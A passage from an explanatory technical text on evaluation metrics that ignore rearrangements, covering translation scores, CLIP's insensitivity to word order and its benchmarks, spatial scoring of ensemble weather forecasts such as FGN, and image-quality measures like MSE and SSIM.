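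String-based scores can also fall too much when words are shuffled. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, tested 29 metrics on six Indian languages. Of the changes they made to translations, shuffling caused the largest drop in ROUGE, an overlap score related to BLEU. A drop is right when the shuffle produces nonsense, but word order in these languages is flexible, so a score that depends on matching neighbouring words may also penalise an order a native speaker would accept.

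#### Translation evaluation in 2025 and 2026

BLEU is still used as a baseline. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human judgements in 16 language pairs. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then rated it from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4.1 agreed most closely with people about which of two systems was better, at 0.85 on the organisers' scale, compared with 0.77 for BLEU. BLEU did better than GPT-4.1 at comparing individual translations of the same passage, at 0.54 compared with 0.49. The organisers had not expected this and could not fully explain it, although the passages were longer and harder than in earlier years and the languages more varied.

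People still decide the official rankings of translation systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that automatic scores may favour systems that use similar scores to choose among their own draft translations. In 2025 the organisers used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would evaluate. For 2026 they planned to have people evaluate every system (*Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation*, 2026). According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems. They labelled each error major or minor but did not record its type, so the data cannot show how many involved word order.

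Developers increasingly use language models as judges in their own tests. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that two learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, no longer agree well with human evaluation. Its developers instead asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge meaning and fluency separately, without a reference. Judging may take less computing power than a model like this uses, since the title of the WMT report on the 2026 metrics competition, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators". Researchers have to find by experiment which rearrangements leave a language model's score unchanged, whereas for BLEU they can work this out from the formula.

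### Matching images with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a caption. The similarity of the two vectors is the model's score for how well they match. In training, the model receives a batch of N images with their N captions and has to work out which belong together. If Sⱼₖ is the score for image j and caption k, the loss for image j is

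−ln( exp(Sⱼⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Sⱼₖ) )

This is close to 0 when the right caption scores much higher than all the others. A similar loss applies to each caption.

The caption network receives the words in order, and nothing in the formula makes CLIP ignore that order. But if a batch contains images of a horse eating grass, a man on a surfboard and a birthday cake, a bag-of-words model, which registers only which words occur in each caption, can match all three images to their captions perfectly. Using word order would hardly reduce its loss, because few batches contain two captions with the same words and different meanings.

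Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, checked this explanation on two standard collections of captioned photographs. They shuffled the words of every caption and asked several models to match images and captions. Most models did only slightly worse, both on this test and when the researchers instead cut each image into nine tiles and shuffled the tiles. Researchers therefore could not tell from the usual matching test whether the models used arrangement at all.

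The researchers then built tests that depend on word order, with more than 50,000 cases. In one, the model chooses between a caption and its reverse, such as a horse eating grass and grass eating a horse. In another, the wrong caption swaps two attributes, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". In two others, the model has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions. Most of the models scored near or below chance on relations. BLIP assigned a probability of 81% to the grass eating the horse, though it did much better on attributes, with 88% correct. The weakness varied by model and by kind of relation.

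#### Scrambled captions as wrong answers

Yuksekgonul and colleagues repaired CLIP by changing the training batches. For each caption, they added a version with two parts swapped, such as two nouns or two verb phrases, as an extra wrong answer. They also added captioned images similar to those already in the batch.

When a batch contains both a caption and its swapped version, a bag-of-words model gives the two the same score, so the right caption can receive at most half of the probability. The loss for that image is then at least ln 2, or about 0.69, however well the model recognises horses and grass. A model has to use word order to get a lower loss.

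The table shows the accuracy of the original CLIP and of the retrained version, called NegCLIP.

| Test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Scrambled captions, COCO photographs | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Scrambled captions, Flickr photographs | 20% | 59% | 91% |

NegCLIP lost little on five ordinary tests of classification and retrieval. By these measures, the repair was cheap and worked well.

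### Answering without the image

Many of the wrong captions in these tests are absurd, such as "the grass is eating the horse", so a model can reject them without using the picture.

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions alone to two text-only models, one that judges whether a statement is plausible and one that judges grammar. On nine of ten existing tasks, at least one of these models beat all 17 versions of CLIP in the comparison. On the scrambled COCO captions, the grammar model was right 74% of the time, compared with 45% for the best CLIP. On the attribute test, the plausibility model was right 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the best CLIP.

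The researchers therefore built a new test, also called SugarCrepe. They used ChatGPT to write fluent, plausible captions that were meant to be wrong, and people removed any that fit the image. The researchers then selected examples so that the two text-only models scored no better than chance. The test includes swaps but no scrambled captions, because scrambled sentences are rarely fluent.

On swaps made in the old way, NegCLIP scored 94%, and a CLIP fine-tuned on the same photographs without the special wrong answers scored 69%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, NegCLIP scored 75% and the other model 71%, while people scored over 99%. NegCLIP's advantage shrank from 25 percentage points to less than five, apparently because most of its gain on the old test came from spotting odd sentences.

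SugarCrepe has a subtler form of the same flaw. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 such benchmarks in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*. On SugarCrepe, a captioning model that received no image scored 82.4%, while a standard CLIP model that received the image scored 72.9%. Filtering the examples had removed the clues that two particular models used, but other models used different clues. On one group of examples, the grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues had used for filtering scored 46%, while a closely related model scored 88.5%.

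A better design uses two images and two captions, as in Winoground, a benchmark from 2022. The captions contain the same words in different orders, and each matches one of the images. A model that ignores the images picks the same caption for both, so it scores zero if the test gives credit only for getting both right. Udandarao and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring. Winoground has only 400 examples, though, and some also require common sense or recognizing small visual details.

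### Harmless rewordings

Even a test that requires the image can miss a second problem, which is that a model may give low scores to reordered captions that are still correct. Every altered caption in NegCLIP's training was wrong, but many alterations don't change the meaning. "The open door and the crouched cat" describes the same scene as "the crouched cat and the open door", so a good model should give both a high score.

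Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested this on 56,191 images. Each image had its original caption, a wrong caption and a harmless rewording, which they call a hard positive. Some rewordings changed the order of phrases, as with the cat and the door, and others replaced a word or phrase, such as "next to" with "near". The table shows how often each model scored the wrong caption below the original, below both correct captions, and between the two, meaning above one correct caption but below the other. NegCLIP was trained with reordered captions, and DAC-LLM with captions in which words were replaced.

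| Model | Type of change | Wrong caption below original | Below both | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Order | 60.5% | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| NegCLIP | Order | 70.9% | 56.7% | 26.4% |
| Trained on both kinds of alteration | Order | 73.2% | 61.1% | 22.9% |
| CLIP | Replacement | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| DAC-LLM | Replacement | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Trained on both kinds of alteration | Replacement | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |

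Training models on altered captions as wrong answers partly corrected their insensitivity to changes in meaning, but it also made them too sensitive to changes that preserve meaning. Kamath and colleagues tested seven models trained this way. On the type of change it had trained on, every model ranked the wrong caption between the two correct ones more often than CLIP did.

The size of the trade-off varied greatly. It was mild for word order, where NegCLIP still ranked both correct captions above the wrong one more often than CLIP did. For replaced words, DAC-LLM's advantage over CLIP fell from 26 percentage points to two when the harmless rewording also had to rank above the wrong caption.

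Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. If every altered caption in training is wrong, a model can succeed by learning to detect alterations without learning which ones change the meaning. The average scores fit this explanation. On the replacement test, DAC-LLM scored harmless synonym substitutions slightly lower (0.131) than wrong captions (0.134), while the original captions scored 0.160.

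The obvious remedy is to train the model to treat harmless alterations as correct. Kamath and colleagues did this with 591,753 captions, each paired with one wrong version and one harmless one. The resulting model gave the best balance on replacements, with average scores of 0.232 for the originals, 0.220 for the wrong captions and 0.231 for the harmless rewordings. But people ranked both correct captions above the wrong one at least 97% of the time, while the model did so only about 60% of the time. On word order, it still scored the wrong caption between the two correct ones slightly more often than the original CLIP did.

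Both kinds of example were necessary, because a model trained only on harmless alterations made the opposite mistake of learning that alterations never matter. Training on harmless reorderings also did little to help the model handle replaced words, and vice versa. Someone who repairs a model this way therefore has to anticipate each type of change it should ignore, as well as each type it should notice.

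### Where current models stand

These experiments mostly tested CLIP and related models from 2021 to 2024. They are poor evidence about the large multimodal models of 2026, which process captions with far more capable language models and probably handle ordinary word order much better. High scores on the older benchmarks would not show that they do, because Udandarao and colleagues showed that models can pass many of these benchmarks without the image. A convincing test would require a model to match two images with two captions and to accept harmless rewordings of both captions.

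Kamath and colleagues note that developers also use CLIP-type scores to filter image–caption pairs collected from the web and to grade the output of image generators. In those uses, the absolute score matters as well as the ranking. DAC-LLM lowered the average score of correct captions from 0.234 to 0.160, so a developer who replaced CLIP with it and kept the old cutoff could throw away many good pairs.

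## Weather forecasts trained one location at a time

CLIP's training formula allowed the model to use word order, but doing so helped little on the training data. Some recent weather models have the opposite problem. Their training formula scores each location separately, so it ignores how the weather at one place is related to the weather at another. At least one of these models still forecasts combinations of weather across locations very well.

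Small errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow quickly, so weather services run a model many times with slight variations. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run, or member, describes one possible future for the whole map. If 15 of 50 members predict heavy rain in a town, the forecast probability of heavy rain there is 30%.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the ensemble at one place with what happened there. For N members with values x₁, …, x_N and an observed value y, it is

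CRPS = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2N²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is the members' average distance from the observation, and the second is half their average distance from one another. Lower scores are better. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by putting every member at the median, which would hide the uncertainty. With both terms, a large ensemble gets the best expected score when its members have the same distribution as the weather. Statisticians call a score proper if the true distribution gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. CRPS is strictly proper for one quantity at one place.

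### Two towns and one storm

Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring 40 mm of rain to each of two neighbouring towns or to miss them both. At each town, two members of a four-member ensemble have 40 mm and two are dry, but the members with rain at one town may differ from those with rain at the other.

| Pairing | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Chance of 40 mm in both towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
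| Wet with wet | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 50% |
| Mixed | 0 and 0 | 0 and 40 | 40 and 0 | 40 and 40 | 25% |
| Wet with dry | 0 and 40 | 0 and 40 | 40 and 0 | 40 and 0 | 0% |

If the storm hits, the members at each town are on average 20 mm from the observation, and half the average distance between members is 10 mm. CRPS is therefore 20 − 10 = 10 at both towns in every row, and it is also 10 if the storm misses. But an emergency service with enough crews for one flooded town would ask for help if it saw the first forecast and not if it saw the third.

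Shuffling the ensemble members at one town is a recombination, so it changes the joint distribution but not the distribution at any single town. If 50 members have different values at each of two towns, there are 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, ways to pair those values, and all of them give the same average CRPS.

Skok and Pic (2026), in *A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields*, show the same thing on a line of 101 points. They built some ensembles whose members varied smoothly along the line and others whose members were rough, with the same probabilities at each point in both. The average CRPS differed only because the ensembles were finite.

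### Scores that compare places

One remedy is to combine the forecasts for different places before scoring them. The average rainfall over the two towns is 0, 0, 40 and 40 in the first pairing but 20 in every member of the third, so the CRPS of the average depends on the pairing.

The energy score instead treats the whole map as a single point in a space with one dimension for each place:

ES = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2N²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

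Here xᵢ and y are lists of values for all the places, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. With one place, the energy score is the same as CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper for the joint distribution, so in theory a forecast with the wrong pairing always has a worse expected score.

Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed the variogram score in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015). It looks only at differences between places:

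VS = Σ ( |y_a − y_b|^p − average over members of |x_a − x_b|^p )²

The sum runs over all pairs of places a and b, and p is often set to 0.5. The table gives each score for the two towns, and the figures are the same whether the storm hits or misses.

| Pairing | CRPS at each town | CRPS of the two-town average | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet with wet | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 0 |
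| Mixed | 10 | 12.5 | 17.1 | 10 |
| Wet with dry | 10 | 20 | 25.9 | 40 |

The energy score distinguishes the pairings well here, but it can do so poorly when there are more places. The squared distance between a member and the observation is the sum of the squared local errors, and its average over the members is the same however one pairs the local values. In the example, it is 1,600 for all three pairings. The pairing affects the energy score only because the formula takes a square root before averaging. When many places contribute largely separate errors, the sum varies little from member to member, so taking the root first makes little difference. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) cites several studies that found the energy score too sensitive to local performance compared with dependence between places.

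The variogram score captures dependence between the towns but not the overall level of the forecast, much as Moran's I captures position but not the size of the differences. If a forecaster adds 100 mm to every value at both towns, the differences between the towns stay the same, and the first pairing still gets a perfect 0. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) gives this as the reason the score is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) therefore recommends using several scores together.

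The energy score can be better than the variogram score at detecting wrong correlations. In the tests in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), it distinguished them from right ones more reliably, although the variogram score became more reliable when the true correlations were larger.

### One noise vector for the whole globe

Google DeepMind's FGN, described in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known case of a weather model that learned good joint structure from local scores. FGN forecasts global weather for 15 days in six-hour steps. At each step it outputs about 87 million numbers for temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at many heights on a quarter-degree grid.

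In training, the network produces two members for each example. The loss at each location is a version of CRPS corrected for small ensembles:

½ ( |x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂| )

For each location, variable and height, the loss is 0 if the observation lies between the two members, and otherwise the distance from the observation to the nearer member. The network can't get a low loss by always putting one member far above the observation and the other far below, because it produces them independently and both would often land on the same side. The total loss is a weighted average over all locations, variables and heights. Swapping the two members' values at only one location would leave it unchanged.

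The ensemble members differ because each receives its own random input of 32 numbers, newly drawn at every step. The network's normalisation layers use these numbers to rescale and shift its internal signals. The learned rule that turns the numbers into scales and shifts is the same at every location, so a new draw alters the network's calculations in the same way across the globe. Alet and colleagues trained four copies of the network separately and took 14 members from each to form the full ensemble of 56.

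#### The comparison with GenCast

They compared FGN with GenCast, Google DeepMind's previous model. GenCast is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a forecast in many small steps, and it is trained explicitly to model the joint distribution of the next weather state. On ordinary CRPS, FGN was better for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by an average of 6.5%. FGN was trained to improve this score, so the result doesn't show how well it captures joint structure.

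Alet and colleagues tested joint structure by pooling the forecasts over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across and computing the CRPS of the pooled values. FGN was better than GenCast by an average of 8.7% for area averages and 7.5% for area maxima. It was also 4.8% better on wind speed, which depends on how two separately forecast wind components combine. Its average tracks for tropical cyclones three to five and a half days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's with one day less lead time, though part of that advantage comes from FGN's shorter time step.

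Pooled scores also improve when local forecasts improve, so these figures don't measure the arrangement alone. But in the two-town example, the worst pairing doubles the pooled CRPS, so a model that paired places badly would be unlikely to do better so consistently.

Because FGN is also larger than GenCast, Alet and colleagues tested a single, smaller copy with GenCast's capacity and 12-hour time step. They trained it on one step at a time, whereas the last stage of FGN's normal training covers up to eight steps in a row. The copy still beat GenCast on more than 90% of the CRPS targets and generally did better on the joint tests. This is stronger evidence than the full FGN's results, because training over several steps makes the loss depend indirectly on arrangement. If a forecast puts the right winds with the wrong pressures at one step, its local forecasts at the next step get worse.

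#### Why it worked

The loss can't explain the result because, as Alet and colleagues point out, a separate model for each location could minimise CRPS everywhere without capturing any spatial correlation. They attribute FGN's joint structure to the noise. All the variation among the 87 million outputs at a given step comes from 32 numbers, so the network has little freedom to vary places independently. They speculate that learning how the places depend on one another is then the easiest way to improve all the local scores at once. The test with the smaller copy doesn't check this explanation, since it changed the model's size and training but kept the shared noise.

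Shared noise probably doesn't guarantee the right pairing by itself. Suppose a single random number z determines the rain in both towns. If both are wet when z is positive, the pairing is right. If one is wet when z is positive and the other when z is negative, both local scores are just as good but the pairing is wrong. FGN also applies the same learned rule at every location. The network receives similar inputs for neighbouring towns in similar weather, so the same z is likely to push both towards rain.

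Different pairings can have the same CRPS, but the model's architecture makes some of them much easier to learn than others. Training can therefore produce a good arrangement even when the objective ignores arrangement, if the architecture makes a good one easy to learn.

The architecture can also add patterns that aren't in the weather. Some of FGN's forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the mesh the network computes on. They are most visible in humidity high in the atmosphere, which had a small weight in the loss. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 numbers may be slightly too few, which would cause the network to create false correlations between nearby points. They also replaced one trained copy because its forecasts were unstable.

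AIFS-ENS, the machine-learned ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), adds independent noise at each of 40,320 points, according to *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026).

#### When the architecture supplies too little

In *STIPP*, Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026) found a case where local training was not enough, even with 32 shared random numbers. Their model forecasts temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation at 122 stations in the French Alps for each of the next 42 hours. They trained one version on the CRPS of each hour separately and another on an energy score computed over all 42 hours at a station together.

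The two versions had almost identical CRPS, at 0.76 each for temperature and 0.62 and 0.63 for wind. But the CRPS version's precipitation members at Zermatt were smooth, ordered curves, more like the percentiles of a distribution than possible sequences of showers. The energy score produced more realistic sequences, although they still varied too little from hour to hour, especially for wind and precipitation. It also slightly improved the match between nearby stations, which neither loss scored directly. For wind, the variogram score fell from 2.47 to 2.33.

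Landry and colleagues suggest that the difference from FGN comes from how the models handle time. FGN calculates each step from the previous two, so its architecture links successive hours. STIPP outputs all 42 hours at once, so it has to learn more of the relationship between hours from the loss.

### Eight tide gauges

A model trained differently can also score well at each location while getting the arrangement across locations wrong. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, forecast weekly sea level up to 12 weeks ahead at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, from Eastport, Maine, to Key West, Florida. They used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from all eight values together instead of training on CRPS, so its training objective depends on the joint distribution.

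They compared 500-member forecasts from 2022 to 2025 with climatology, here 500 random draws from past sea levels in the same calendar week. They expressed each result as a skill score, 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to climatology's, so a positive number means the model did better.

The model beat climatology on CRPS at every station and lead time. On the energy score, it beat climatology at two and four weeks and did about as well at eight and twelve. It did worse than climatology on the variogram score at every lead time.

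#### The shuffle test

To measure how much the connections between stations contributed to each score, Howard and Barnes shuffled the 500 values at each station independently. This preserves every local distribution, and therefore CRPS, but destroys the connections. They then recomputed the energy and variogram scores and did the same for climatology. The more a score worsens after shuffling, the more the connections had contributed to it.

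Shuffling barely changed the energy score, and the change was hardly larger for the model than for climatology. The energy score therefore mostly reflected the model's good local forecasts. Shuffling worsened the variogram score considerably, and by more for the model than for climatology. So the model had learned something about how the stations vary together, but its forecasts of the differences between them were still worse than random draws from the past.

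The variogram score depends on how much each station varies as well as on the correlations between stations, so a poor score could come partly from the wrong spread at individual stations. But the results for individual pairs point to the correlations. The largest deficit was between Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, where observed sea levels have a correlation of 0.98 and the model seems to have made them even more strongly correlated. Several pairs that included a southern station had almost no deficit. Because the error varied so much between pairs, no simple adjustment to all the correlations would remove it.

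#### Control experiments

The tide-gauge model had only 26 years of training data, so Howard and Barnes tested whether more data would help. They used Lorenz-96, a chaotic system of 40 equations arranged in a ring that researchers often use as a toy atmosphere. They trained diffusion models on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data. The longest period is about twice that covered by ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. At a lead of about five days, CRPS skill and variogram skill both grew with more data, but variogram skill always lagged. At ten days, CRPS skill kept growing while variogram skill stayed near zero. A linear regression showed the same pattern, so the gap is not peculiar to diffusion models.

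They then compared several kinds of ensemble at a five-day lead time by dividing each one's variogram skill by its CRPS skill. A ratio of 1 means the two skills are equal.

| Ensemble | Variogram skill ÷ CRPS skill |
|---|---|
| True equations, tiny changes to the starting state | 1.02 |
| True equations, changes large enough to match the diffusion model's spread | 0.91 |
| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
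| Deterministic neural network, with the same two sizes of change | 0.42–0.58 |

Chaos therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap. Howard and Barnes conclude that the failure is specific to learned models and that forecasters should keep using physics-based models alongside them. The experiment only partly supports the first conclusion, because the ensemble in the top two rows uses the same equations that generated the data. No physics-based model of the real ocean or atmosphere has that advantage.

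The training objective alone doesn't determine whether a model's joint forecasts are good. FGN's were good even though its loss ignores the arrangement, while the tide-gauge model's were poor even though its loss depends on it. The type of model doesn't determine this either, since GenCast, a strong model, is a diffusion model like the tide-gauge one.

### Training on neighbouring points

If a local loss leaves the arrangement to the architecture, one alternative is to train on a score that depends on it. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, tried this with AIFS-CRPS, a global model originally trained only on local scores. They kept the architecture and data the same and trained one version on CRPS, one on the energy score of the whole globe, and one on a graph energy score. The graph energy score is the average,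 over all grid points, of the energy score for each point together with its 16 nearest neighbours.

The three versions had broadly similar forecast skill. Outside the tropics, they were practically indistinguishable. In the tropics, the version trained with the graph energy score did somewhat better than the one trained with CRPS, and the version trained with the global energy score did somewhat worse. Lang and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they judged the forecasts by either energy score instead of CRPS.

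In separate runs with smaller models, they compared 12 losses by how realistically the forecasts varied at different distances. CRPS and the global energy score both controlled small-scale variation poorly, which fits the energy score's weakness when there are many places. Every loss that explicitly included spatial scale made the forecasts more realistic.

One such loss smooths the forecast and the observations over distances of about 100, 200, 400 and 800 km, separates the coarse patterns from the finer ones, and applies CRPS to each. Because smoothing averages neighbouring points, the loss depends on how their values combine, like the CRPS of the two-town average. According to Lang and colleagues, the operational version of ECMWF's AIFS ensemble now uses this kind of loss.

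Another approach breaks each map into waves of different lengths and scores the strength of each wave. This penalises a forecast that is too smooth, but it ignores where the waves are. Rotating a whole forecast around the Earth's axis, so that Europe's weather fell on North America, would leave the strengths unchanged. Modellers therefore add this score to local CRPS, which depends on location. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) combines them for a regional forecast with points 2.5 km apart.

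Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, also add a term for wave strength to the loss. With it, they could train stably with a noise vector of 3,328 numbers, so the loss had some of the effect that Alet and colleagues attribute to FGN's short vector. Their model did worse than GenCast in the first two days and better at around eight to ten days.

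These repairs require choices that the local score did not require. Lang and colleagues found that the weights given to different scales and variables could matter at least as much as the method used to include them. A wave-based loss without such weights improved the small scales less than the smoothing method did, but with weights the results looked very similar. Lang and colleagues estimated the weights roughly from the data and trained briefly at low resolution. They caution that larger models might need less help from the loss.

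#### What neighbourhoods leave out

A score computed only on neighbourhoods can still miss dependence over longer distances. Suppose four towns lie in a row. The two in the middle are always dry, and each end town has rain in half of the ensemble members. In one ensemble, the end towns are wet in the same members, while in another, exactly one of them is wet in each member. If a neighbourhood is a town and the towns next to it, no neighbourhood contains both ends, so every local joint distribution and every neighbourhood score is the same for the two ensembles. The difference between the ensembles would matter to a relief agency that serves the whole row.

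Lang and colleagues deal with this by adding the global energy score, with a weight of 0.1, to the graph energy score. The combination is strictly proper because any forecast with the wrong long-range dependence has a worse expected global score. But this guarantee may not help much in practice, since the global energy score is only weakly sensitive to dependence when there are many places.

Ocean modellers have another reason to score neighbourhoods, because coastlines make it hard to break a map of the sea into waves. In *DLESyM-Ocean*, Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues (2026) train a model of sea ice and the upper ocean on energy scores for overlapping patches of three by three grid cells, each patch roughly 330 km across. They rejected CRPS because it does not enforce spatial coherence, and the global energy score because it made training unstable. In patches that include land,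 the score leaves out the land cells and scales up the rest.

They describe the patch score as strictly proper, which is true for the cells within one patch. The example of the four towns shows why this does not extend to the whole ocean. Their model nevertheless produced coherent ensembles and reproduced the broad, Pacific-wide pattern of the 2023 El Niño, although it underestimated the peak. These results can't be credited to the patch score alone, because the model also uses a shared vector of 32 random numbers, as FGN does, and in these runs it received the observed winds and pressures throughout, which carry information about long-range patterns in the ocean.

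## How to find the rearrangements an objective ignores

White's checkerboard, the reordered phrases that leave a BLEU score unchanged and the shuffled members of a weather ensemble are all examples that somebody had to think of. A more systematic search has four steps:

1. Work out from the formula which changes leave the score the same.
2. Generate pairs of outcomes that differ by such a change and therefore have equal scores.
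3. Find out whether the difference matters, by asking people or by measuring its consequences.
4. Run the test in reverse, by making changes that people don't care about and checking whether the score moves.

Step 1 is often easier than it sounds. To prove that a score ignores every reordering of N values, you only need to show that swapping any two neighbouring values never changes it, because a series of such swaps can produce any order. But checking the formula may not be enough if a trained model supplies the values. Process reward models, for example, score each reasoning step, and *EST-PRM* (2026) examines models that average these scores into a final score. An average ignores order, but each step's score may depend on the steps before it, so reordering the steps can still change the result.

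In step 3, the choice between asking people and measuring consequences depends on why the arrangement matters. People can say which of two photographs looks better, but few could tell from two vaccination maps which city will have the larger measles outbreak. A transmission model or a record of past outbreaks is a better test there. *CRoS* (2026) measures a consequence automatically. It reorders the lines of a language model's written reasoning without changing them, then computes how much less likely the model's original answer becomes.

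### Squared error in images

Engineers have long used the mean squared error (MSE) to measure how far a processed image departs from the original:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 255, and N is the number of pixels. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, list what this formula ignores. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so the MSE stays the same if someone rearranges the pixels of both images in the same way. It also stays the same if some of the errors change sign, or if someone adds the same errors to a different original.

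To test the effect of reordering, Wang and Bovik added random noise to a copy of a photograph. They then sorted the original's pixels by brightness, which turned it into a smooth gradient, and reordered the noisy copy's pixels in the same way. The MSE between the two images was 404 before and after. But the noise looked much worse on the gradient, probably because the photograph's textures had partly hidden it.

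They also altered a photograph of Albert Einstein in several ways. The table gives the MSE and two alternative scores, whose best possible value is 1.

| Change to the photograph | MSE | SSIM | CW-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness | 309 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Contrast | 306 | 0.928 | 0.938 |
| Blur | 308 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Random noise | 309 | 0.576 | 0.814 |
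| Slight rotation | 590 | 0.549 | 0.917 |
| Slight zoom | 694 | 0.505 | 0.925 |
| Slight shift to the right | 871 | 0.404 | 0.933 |

The first five versions have almost the same MSE, but the one with altered brightness looks nearly perfect and the compressed one looks badly damaged. These changes alter the pixel values as well as their arrangement, so rearrangement is not the only reason images with equal MSE can differ in quality.

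SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches from the same place in both images and averages the results. Leaving out some small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for a patch is

SSIM = [2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] × [2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness of the two patches, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, and σₓᵧ is their covariance. The first factor is 1 if the patches are equally bright on average. The second is 1 if they have the same contrast and the same pattern of light and dark.

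Suppose a patch has an average brightness of 100. Adding 20 to every pixel gives an MSE of 400 and changes only the first factor of SSIM, so SSIM is 2 × 100 × 120 / (100² + 120²) = 0.98. Adding 20 to some pixels and subtracting it from others at random also gives an MSE of 400. The average brightness stays about the same, but the variance rises by 400, so SSIM is about 2σₓ² / (2σₓ² + 400). SSIM is then 0.93 in a textured patch with a standard deviation of 50, but 0.33 in a smooth one with a standard deviation of 10. SSIM therefore depends on where the noise falls. In Wang and Bovik's sorted image, where neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, SSIM dropped from 0.859 to 0.148.

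The last three rows of the table test for the reverse problem, an unwanted sensitivity. Rotating, zooming or shifting the photograph slightly hardly affects its quality, but the MSE roughly doubles or triples because each pixel now lines up with a different part of the picture. SSIM, which removed the unwanted invariance, is also too sensitive to these changes, and its scores for these images are even lower than for the noisy one. Wang and Bovik recommend a variant, CW-SSIM, which breaks each image into small local waves. A slight shift changes the phases of neighbouring waves by about the same amount, and CW-SSIM ignores such a uniform change. Its scores for the three images are all above 0.91.

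### Holding one score fixed and pushing another

Wang and Bovik designed most of these examples by hand. Wang and Simoncelli (2004), in *Stimulus Synthesis for Efficient Evaluation and Refinement of Perceptual Image Quality Metrics*, had already proposed a way to automate the search. The strongest test of a score would compare the best-looking and worst-looking images that share the same value. Someone would have to look at every candidate to find those two images, so Wang and Simoncelli used a second score to pick likely ones. The second score doesn't have to measure quality well, since it is used only to expose weaknesses in the first.

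Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, illustrate the idea with a bright square on a darker background. One formula for the contrast people see is the difference in brightness, and another is that difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100, and the search starts with a background of 20 and a square of 40.

| Held fixed | One extreme | Other extreme | Value of the other formula |
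|---|---|---|---|
| Difference = 20 | 10, 30 | 80, 100 | 2 and 0.25 |
| Ratio = 1 | 10, 20 | 50, 100 | 10 and 50 |

If people see much more contrast between 10 and 30 than between 80 and 100, the difference is a poor formula for contrast. If they see about equal contrast in the two cases in the bottom row, the ratio matches what they see in the hardest test within this range.

Images have too many pixels to solve the problem this way, so a computer searches in small steps. To hold MSE fixed and vary SSIM, it does the following:

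1. Add random noise to an original photograph and compute both scores for the result.
2. Calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect each score. These two lists of effects are the gradients, G_MSE and G_SSIM.
3. Remove the part of G_SSIM that would also change the MSE, which leaves the direction G = G_SSIM − [(G_SSIM · G_MSE) / (G_MSE · G_MSE)] G_MSE.
4. Change the pixels slightly in this direction, then correct any small drift in the MSE.
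5. Repeat from step 2 until SSIM stops rising. Then return to the noisy photograph and move in the opposite direction until SSIM stops falling.

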